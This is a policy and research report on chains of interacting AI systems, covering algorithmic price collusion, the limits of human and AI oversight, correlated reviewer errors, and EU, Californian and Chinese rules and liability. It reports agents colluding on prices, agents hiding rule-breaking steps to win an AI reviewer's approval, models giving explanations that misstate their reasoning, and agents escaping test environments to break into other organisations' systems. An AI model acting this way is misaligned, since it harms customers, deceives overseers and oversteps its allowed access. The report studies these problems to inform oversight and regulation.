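Some economists doubt that high prices among older pricing algorithms show coordination, because an algorithm that tries too few prices may never discover that a lower one is more profitable. The experiment with edited plans partly answers this objection for language models by showing that concern about price wars affects their prices. Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Their main test had only two firms and no outside shocks, so it is better evidence that such pricing can happen than of how much it would raise prices in a real shop.

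Some evidence comes from real markets, though it involves older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose when two local rivals both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### What happens when sellers use different models

Competing shops may well use different models, which could make high prices harder to sustain. Lee tested small, cheap models from four companies in the four-seller market. The table shows how much of the extra profit available at the best group price the sellers captured when all four used the same model.

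| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

GPT's result was bad for customers. Its prices rose above the price that would have been best for the sellers, and so many customers stopped buying that the sellers lost out too.

On average, mixing models did not detectably lower the sellers' profits. Only markets with one seller of each model had significantly lower profits than the average single-model market. Including Gemini tended to raise the sellers' profits, because it started with the highest prices and kept them high. Yet in mixed markets Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers. This could complicate any rule that punishes firms according to how their agents behave, because the seller that did most to raise prices did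 not gain most from them.

A merchant who wants to avoid collusion can't rely on asking the model about it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Telling agents not to collude may not be enough either. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways to stop collusion in simulated markets, and Lee reports that such instructions did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did.

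Shoppers' agents can also make the problem worse through their own biases. *Institutional AI* describes research in which sellers and their platform learned to exploit the weaknesses of shopping agents, again without any agreement. In the kettle example, the seller might learn that buying agents usually accept the first offer, so it might reply instantly with a price of $39. The platform, which earns a commission on each sale, might learn to deliver the quickest and most expensive offers first. The shopper would then keep $1 of the $10 surplus.

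## Can people still oversee chains of AI systems?

People can still oversee a chain of AI systems as a whole by setting limits, checking samples and stopping it when something looks wrong. But in a busy chain they can't check most individual actions, and they get worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. AI reviewers can take over some of the checking, mainly where there is a clear measure of success, but they often make the same mistakes as one another.

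### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough. An overseer who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do so creates only an illusion of control.

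An overseer has to see what a system did, understand it, have the time and authority to intervene, and be able to stop or undo the system's action. All of this gets harder when one system's output feeds the next, as the kettle example shows.

| What the overseer needs | Checking one AI-written review | Checking a purchase at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| To see the action | The whole review is on the screen | The shopper sees a kettle and a price, but not the complaints that the filter discarded |
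| To understand it | An employee can compare the review with the kettle | The reason for the agent's choice may lie in training data that the shopper has never seen |
| Time and authority | The employee can reject the review | The shopper can refuse the kettle but can't change the filter, while the firm's staff can change the filter but may never see the purchase |
| To undo it | The employee can delete the review | The shopper can return the kettle, but deleting a bad review does not change a model that has already trained on it |

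Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites experiments in which models gave coherent reasons that often did not reflect what had determined their answers.

Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight between people with different powers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer might watch for errors across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the developers to retrain the model. This division suits a chain in which nobody can see or change everything, but it works only if the radiologist's corrections reach the other two. No one has yet measured the framework's effect on harm.

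### How much one person can check

Suppose the systems in a chain take 2,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one:

3,600 seconds / 30 seconds = 120 actions an hour

120 / 2,000 = 6%

Checking all 2,000 actions an hour would take 17 reviewers working without a break. If 20 of those actions were wrong, one reviewer checking a random sample would see about one on average, and the other 19 would go ahead. The reviewer would have about a 71% chance of seeing at least one each hour, so they would soon discover that something was wrong but would not have prevented most of the damage.

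Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

About four tasks in ten would contain at least one failed step. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require each step to fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Errors in real chains are rarely independent. An agent that misreads its instructions may get many steps of the same task wrong, so more tasks are flawless but the bad ones are worse. A later step can also catch an earlier mistake. For both reasons, the 61% is an illustration rather than a forecast. Still, even the strongest models need checking. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organisation.

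### How overseeing wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that oversight also damages the abilities it depends on. Its three authors work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society. They start from the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

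Attention suffers first, because agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time in such situations, although they had the information to catch the problem. According to research cited in the position paper, experienced programmers similarly treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

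Skills take longer to fade. In the World Economic Forum article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. Someone who starts a career this way might never develop that ability. The evidence for this in work with agents is still limited. The position paper cites studies of lost skill under automation, users' own reports and an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That experiment provides little evidence about whether those people would miss an agent's mistake.

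The paper also describes how poor oversight could affect training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more such plans, which people would then examine even less. The paper presents this loop as something that could happen without anyone intending it, but does not show it happening.

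They propose six kinds of remedy, which developers and employers would use together.

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The user records their own decision before seeing the agent's, or must verify a consequential action before it goes ahead |
| Better choice of what people review | The agent presents related actions as one batch, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
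| Monitoring of the oversight itself | Managers plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Separate roles | The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval |

Some of these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long reviewers spend on each item is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge their performance. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

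The paper answers several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The paper replies that explanations can be wrong and that tired people don't read them closely. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the six remedies work, and the paper leaves most of that testing to later research.

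### Does adding a person help?

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the way companies and public bodies use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people. It calls this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, when nobody has shown that the person has any effect. It distinguishes receiving information from having control. A manager who gets a copy of every decision is "in the loop" in the everyday sense, but may not be able to change any of them.

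A review of more than 100 studies found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Adding a human check could therefore become less useful, or even harmful, as models improve.

That finding doesn't justify removing the person. A team that does worse than its better member may still do better than its weaker one, and oversight has purposes besides average accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a few good decisions may be worth having if they also prevent one disaster. But the review is a good reason to ask for evidence that a particular human check works.

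Relins and Birks argue that a police force can't have both the full time savings of general-purpose AI and meaningful oversight of it. By general-purpose AI they mean systems built on language models that can attempt almost any task. An older, specialised tool might give a risk score, which an officer combines with knowledge of the case. A language model can write the whole analysis. To find a mistake in it, the officer has to work out the correct analysis, so the model saves no time.

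Some work is much faster to check than to do. An officer can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the witness's statement in much less time than it would take to write the summary. Checking for omissions saves less time, because the officer has to read the statement to discover that the summary left out something important.

Relins and Birks also point out a weakness in reserving human review for high-stakes decisions. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. In a chain, the harmful mistake may occur at a step that nobody classed as important. They therefore want police forces to treat a whole chain as general-purpose AI if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, and to pause operational use until researchers have developed suitable tests. Their paper is an argument and reports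 no new experiment.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against the gloomier view comes from a software company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if weaker oversight had let through many more bad changes.

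Over the same period, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before because the total grew so much, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

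The share of reversed changes is an incomplete measure of quality. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change rather than reverse the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. But they found that bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change. They also warn that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

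The study is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse at this company, which had generous budgets for AI tools. It does not show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary, because some software faults take years to appear.

### Can AI systems do the reviewing?

Anthropic warns in *Automated alignment researchers* that models may one day write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. People would then need help from other AI systems to tell whether the code did what they wanted.

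AI systems can already do a lot of this kind of work when success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing, testing and improving training methods. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

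The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the researchers had made proposals for. This comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts.

The experiment depended on several layers of checking. Before each attempt, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that a person could read, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), not counting any that went undetected. Some agents hid a step that broke the rules to get the AI reviewer's approval. People also chose the tests, so the agents did not have to decide which behaviour was bad or how to measure it.

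Models do much worse when the task requires that kind of judgement. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%.

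The gap is less certain than it appears from those figures. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers could talk to one another before answering, whereas the models judged alone. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Even so, almost all the models did little or no better than guessing.

AI reviewers can still help the people whose work they review. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials at two academic conferences in which 92.1% of participants found AI feedback helpful. Among participants with theory papers, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Participants could ignore bad advice, so the trials do not show that a model could decide which papers to accept. In *Ignore the Writing* (2026), Kostakos nevertheless expects AI systems to eventually both write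 and review papers, because people can't read as fast as models write. He wants reviewers to mostly ignore how well a paper is written, since anyone can now produce good prose.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Using several AI reviewers seems like an obvious safeguard, but it works only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

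effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if knowing one judge's mistakes doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the judges always fail on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by running five open models with two kinds of prompt each. Their ρ was about 0.21, so the ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

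Stronger models shared more of their errors. On one test, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Using judges from different companies therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

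Other studies also find that AI models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

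Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models. Eleven mixed judges gave as much evidence as 3.8 independent ones. On the same test, however, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong models alone. The mixed group did better on a safety test, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before choosing how to combine the votes.

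One reason to keep people in a chain, even when they are less accurate than the models, is that a person who tends to make different mistakes can catch errors that every model misses. But a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first is more likely to agree with it, so this advantage is greatest when people record their own judgement beforehand.

### Sampling and escalation

People can't read everything, and checking a random sample is the best way to estimate how often a chain goes wrong. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/q clean checks on a particular kind of task before anyone stops reviewing it. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of actions are wrong, a reviewer needs 300 clean checks in a row, which take two and a half hours at 30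 seconds each. For 0.1%, the reviewer needs 3,000 checks, which take 25 hours. The count should start again whenever a model or instruction in the chain changes.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice the errors in front of them. Planted errors can test this, though they may be easier to spot than natural ones. Reviewers also need to know the real error rate. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test in which AI reviewers were told that a system made mistakes 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the documents. When they knew the true rate, they always looked something up and let no wrong figures through.

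Random checks stop few individual errors, so organisations also use escalation, in which an AI reviewer or a fixed rule sends suspicious cases to a person. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 hourly actions are wrong, and an AI reviewer flags 100 actions, including 15 of the wrong ones. The human reviewer can read all 100 and could stop 15 errors, compared with about one in a random sample of 100.

If the AI reviewer shares the agents' blind spot, it will keep missing errors like the other five, and a person who reads only flagged cases will never see them. The human reviewer still has time to check 20 random unflagged actions an hour. Over a 40-hour week, those checks would find about two of the missed errors, enough to reveal the blind spot if someone investigates.

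Some mistakes can't be undone once they are found, so the system has to hold irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, until a person approves them. Approving 30 of these an hour would take a quarter of the reviewer's time and leave too little for all the flagged cases. The organisation would then have to add a reviewer, slow the chain down or let its agents do less. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners. They suggest that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its checks, records and staff skills can support, though they have yet to test whether organisations that do so have fewer failures.

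## Which rules apply when AI outputs feed other AI systems, and where are the gaps?

Different rules apply at different points in the chain, and no single rule covers an output's whole path from the model that wrote it, through later models, to the person it finally affects. The EU and California require developers to publish some facts about their training data, and the EU and China require them to mark much of what their models produce. The EU will also require human oversight of some systems, but not before December 2027. When several companies' agents cause a loss together, who pays depends mostly on contracts and on whether whoever bears the loss can identify the other parties.

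| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Data going in | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for older models |
| California's AB 2013 | Data going in | Since 1 January 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Outputs | Since 1 September 2025 |
| EU marking duty, Article 50(2) | Outputs | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for older systems |
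| EU human oversight, Article 14 | Use | From 2 December 2027; from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |

### What developers must disclose about training data

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market under its own name (the "provider") must publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Providers fill in a European Commission template with separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users' data and synthetic data.

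In the section on synthetic data, providers state whether they generated training data or had it generated for them, for instance by distillation, and name any models on the market that produced it. They give the total amount of training data only in broad ranges, so readers can learn that a provider used synthetic data but not whether it made up 5% or 60% of the total.

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems that developers offer to Californians and have released or substantially changed since January 2022. Developers must post a summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it contains personal information. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation. They may explain why they needed it but don't have to name the model that produced the data.

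If the kettle firm offered its shopping assistant in California, it would therefore have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but not which model wrote the 100,000 reviews. In the EU, it would probably not have to provide a training summary, because a model built for kettle shopping is not general-purpose. The developer of the model that wrote the reviews would have to provide one, but only about that model's own training.

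### Marking what models produce

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. A mark can be information attached to a file or a faint statistical pattern in the words or pixels. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

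Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August got until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The extension did not cover the other transparency duties, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

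The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters among the outputs that need no mark. Both kinds of output carried hidden preferences in the experiments on subliminal learning. A mark would have given a developer a reason to ask which model wrote the data, though it would not have revealed the preference.

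Article 50 also covers agents that deal with people. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidelines, under which developers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Agents must disclose this at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation. A kettle seller who answers the buying agent in person should therefore learn whose agent it is. If the seller also uses an agent, there may be no person in the conversation for the rule to protect, although the seller still has good reason to know who is buying.

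China's measures require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the company that provided the AI service. Platforms have to check uploaded files for the metadata label and tell users when content is AI-generated or probably is. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. They go further than Article 50(2) because they cover the platform that spreads an output as well as the service that generated it. But the labels are mainly meant to inform people who view the content, and developers who collect it for training benefit only incidentally.

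### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The article also names automation bias and requires oversight measures to help the overseer stay aware of it, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law.

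The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum work.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to the dates given in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. An employer whose screening model favors AI-written résumés therefore has another year before Article 14 applies to that model. A shopping agent is not high-risk, so Article 14 will not apply to it even then. A design rule also cannot by itself ensure that overseers can cope with the volume of work.

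### Three tiers of shared governance

A rule or contract is useful only if it binds the parties involved. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort uses of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote the report for Australia's industry department, but it is not government policy.

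- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent. It can set their permissions, read all their logs and shut any of them down.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which the members or a marketplace may write. Each organisation controls only its own agents.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Some may follow shared standards voluntarily, but an organisation has to assume that any agent it meets could be hostile.

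A company can change tier without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an AI agent to deal with it, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern, and its tests may have covered only human customers.

The upper tiers are partly a forecast. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents from different parts of their own business, let alone from other businesses. Many of the failures they describe come from simulations or invented examples.

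### One bad purchase at each tier

Suppose a hotel needs 250 kettles. A manager sets the buying agent's spending limit at $20,000 by mistake and corrects it to $10,000 the next day, but the agent checked its limit only once, when the negotiation began. It orders 500 kettles at $36 each, and the seller's agent accepts. A payment agent confirms that the order came from the hotel's agent and transfers $18,000. The hotel has spent $9,000 on kettles it doesn't need. Reid and colleagues describe a similar purchase of server hardware, without the payment agent.

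Under singular governance, all three agents belong to the same hotel group, which buys from its own supply division. The group bears the loss whichever agent failed, and it can send the spare kettles back to its warehouse. That leaves only the question of which team should answer for the mistake, which the group can settle in advance by naming an owner for each agent. It can prevent a repeat by making agents recheck their authority before every important action. If an outside vendor runs the buying agent, the hotel may have a claim under their contract.

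Under federated governance, the hotel, the seller and the payment service have joined one marketplace, and who pays depends on its terms. If the terms bind members to whatever their agents agree to, the hotel pays. If the terms include a cooling-off period, the hotel can cancel, and some of the risk moves to the seller, who may have turned other buyers away. The payment service is responsible if it accepted a duty to check the current limit. A shared log would show when the manager changed the limit and when the agents closed the deal.

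In an open environment, the buying agent found the seller online and the two sides share no terms, but ordinary contract and payment law still applies. An identifiable seller could argue that it was entitled to rely on the hotel's agent's apparent authority, and the hotel might well lose. If the hotel cannot trace the seller's agent to anyone, it can turn only to its own vendor and the payment company. Reid and colleagues leave legal doctrine out of their report, so their tiers show whom the hotel could reach but not who would win in court.

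The links in one purchase can also belong to different tiers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A hotel that met its seller on the open web could still pay through a system with shared rules.

The loss is harder to assign when nobody has made a clear mistake. In another of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee for delivery on "03-07-2026", meaning 7 March. A supplier's agent could just as reasonably read that as 3 July. If the same confusion made the hotel's kettles arrive four months after it opened, each company's records would show that its agent had done its job.

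### No duty to trace data across generations

Suppose model A writes training data for model B, and B writes training data for model C. Under the EU template, C's provider names B but does not have to name A. A reader could look for A in B's own summary, but B may be an older model that does not need one until August 2027, or one that its developer never put on the EU market.

Reused datasets make it harder to trace where training data came from. The synthetic data section covers data that the provider generated or ordered, so a collection that another company generated and published can appear simply as a public dataset. Motif 3's developers, for instance, relied heavily on NVIDIA's published collections. Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules on the quality of data for high-risk systems. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated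 Data* that these rules are insufficient because they bind AI developers but place no direct duties on data suppliers.

A rule could require anyone who sells or publishes synthetic data to pass on the names of the model that generated it and that model's base model. Buyers need those facts to judge the risk of hidden traits, and whoever generated the data already knows most of them. This duty would be easier to justify than requiring a complete record of every dataset's origins, which would be expensive, could reveal trade secrets and would be impossible for most web pages.

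### Labels that disappear in reuse

Article 50(2) requires the provider of the system that generates the output to mark it. Copying a chatbot's answer into a web page leaves behind any information attached to the original file. A pattern in the wording can survive copying, but it weakens when a person edits the text or a developer has another model rephrase it for training. The rephrased version might carry the second model's mark, but it would probably have lost the first model's.

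Developers also clean the pages they collect, keeping the main text and discarding most of the rest, which can include the label. Article 50 does not require them to keep the label or record that it was there. China's ban on malicious removal of labels may not cover routine cleaning.

Imperfect labels would still help a developer leave out some AI text. But they would be a poor way to find human text, because an unmarked page could also be AI writing that predates the rules or has lost its mark.

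### Duties that cover one system at a time

Most duties in the AI Act fall on a system's provider or its deployer, the organisation that uses it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as a shopper with a buying agent, have no duties as deployers. Even if four sellers' pricing agents each met every applicable requirement, customers could still pay more because the agents followed one another's prices.

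The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider such misuse when they assess risks. But a provider cannot easily test its system against rivals' agents that it has never seen, and the requirement does not cover most commercial agents because they are not high-risk.

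Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations in a shared environment should have to test their agents together before using them. This would work for a marketplace with known members. But on the open web, no one could assemble all the agents, and the mix would change before the tests ended.

### Liability along a chain

To recover a loss, someone usually has to show who caused it. Reid and colleagues list three reasons this can fail when several agents are involved. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in complete records, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third, as the delivery date example shows.

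The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will help some victims. It treats software as a product, and where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But it protects only individuals, and covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. The hotel could not use it, because it is a business and its loss is purely financial. A shopper who overpaid for a kettle couldn't use it either, because that loss is also purely financial. The Commission also proposed a law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

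That leaves contracts to settle most commercial losses. Companies with more bargaining power can use these contracts to pass losses to smaller suppliers or to customers who accept standard terms without reading them. A third party who suffers a loss has no contract to rely on.

### The disputed research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

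The limits of these exemptions became important in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers believed the research exemption excluded such testing from the Act. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations.

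It is arguable whether the exemption covers these tests. The companies could point out that they had set up simulated tests and never meant to test in the real world, but the agents entered the systems of real organisations. The exemption is also a weak defence for a model that was already on sale when the test took place, since it covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. If a test stayed exempt because its connection to the internet was a mistake, a developer with careless containment would face fewer duties than one that had openly planned a real-world test.

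The exemption affects whether the Commission can use the AI Act to demand better containment before the next test, but it doesn't excuse the break-ins under other laws.

### Identifiers and logs for agents

Reid and colleagues want each running agent to have its own lasting identifier, tied to a named person or organisation that is accountable for it. Identifying only the model would not be enough, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. In the hotel's case, an agent identifier would show who owned the seller's agent. It would also make it harder for one owner to pose as many different owners, which was possible on Moltbook.

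The technical standards for such identifiers already exist, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. The report compares this with the early web, where secure connections became nearly universal after the Let's Encrypt project began giving out free certificates. People who run agents on their own computers may not want identifiers, and nobody can currently make them adopt one. Cancelling an identifier is also difficult because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it.

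Tying every agent to a person also reduces privacy, since a shopper may not want every seller to know who is asking about a product. As a compromise, a trusted body could know each agent's owner and reveal the name only in a dispute. The report also suggests cryptographic proofs, which would let an agent show that it has enough money without revealing the balance.

To record what agents did, Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable chain of log entries that runs from the source data to the action and its effects, with one entry for each handoff between agents. When the agents belong to different companies, each company could sign the entries for its own agents and add them to a log that nobody can secretly alter. A signature prevents the company from later giving a different account, though it does not prove that the entry is true.

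Detailed logs can contain customers' personal information and a company's negotiating limits, so participants will want to share as little as possible. A marketplace could require members to disclose the relevant entries only when there is a dispute. In open environments, logs would help only where both sides chose to keep them and could identify each other.

### Guidance and incident reports

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It gives organisations in the five countries a common reference, but it is not law. Reid and colleagues list it among resources for governing single agents, which have to work properly before a group of them can. The guidance does not settle who pays when agents from several organisations cause a loss together.

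Better information about failures would help whoever writes the next rules. Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harms that have already made the news. Companies find many subtler failures internally but have little reason to publish them, because that could damage their reputations. If a marketplace required its members to share incidents, other buyers whose agents check their limits only once could learn from the hotel's mistake.

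The AI Act's definition of a serious incident would exclude many such cases. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, so an unwanted order of half a truckload of kettles would not qualify. A lower threshold would capture more of the small failures that reveal a pattern, but it would also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Sharing small failures within an industry and reserving formal reports for serious harm would avoid some of that burden.

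### Making developers liable

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

If a buying agent broke into a seller's computers to find the seller's lowest price, the seller could claim against the developer of the agent's model, even if it could not find the agent's owner. The developer is also best able to change how the model behaves. The rule would help the hotel less, because the hotel is not a third party to its own agent's purchase and caused part of the problem by setting the wrong limit.

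One objection to making developers pay for every accident is that they do not choose an agent's tools, limits or instructions. The organisations that use agents would also have less reason to be careful, and developers might stop offering models for risky but useful work. These are reasons to divide the cost between developer and user, but doing so would bring back the difficulty of proving who did what. Liability could also discourage companies from sharing incident reports voluntarily, because a candid report might become evidence against them. Legislators who want both liability and voluntary sharing would probably have to limit how claimants could use such reports.

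### A right to human data

Burden and colleagues argue that companies which collected large amounts of data before generative AI spread in 2022 have an advantage that newcomers may never be able to buy. They compare this data to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments still seek out because it is less radioactive. Established companies also have millions of users who rate answers for free, while a newcomer needs such ratings to build a product good enough to attract users.

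EU competition law gives newcomers only limited help in getting data. Authorities can act against contracts that stop a data holder from supplying others, and can require access to data as a condition of approving a merger. In other cases, a newcomer must show that the holder dominates its market and is hindering access without good reason. Such cases take years, and the holder can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy in its defence. Germany introduced a provision aimed at data access in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective, perhaps because start-ups can't afford long lawsuits against the largest technology companies.

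Burden and colleagues therefore propose new rules. Holders of large human datasets would have to share them for a reasonable fee, and an independent trustee would store data from before 2022 along with any later data it could verify as human. Developers could train on sensitive data without receiving a copy. They would pay royalties into a fund, which might pass some on to the main contributors to the datasets. Large AI platforms would also have to let competitors offer models on them, so that newcomers could collect their own human feedback.

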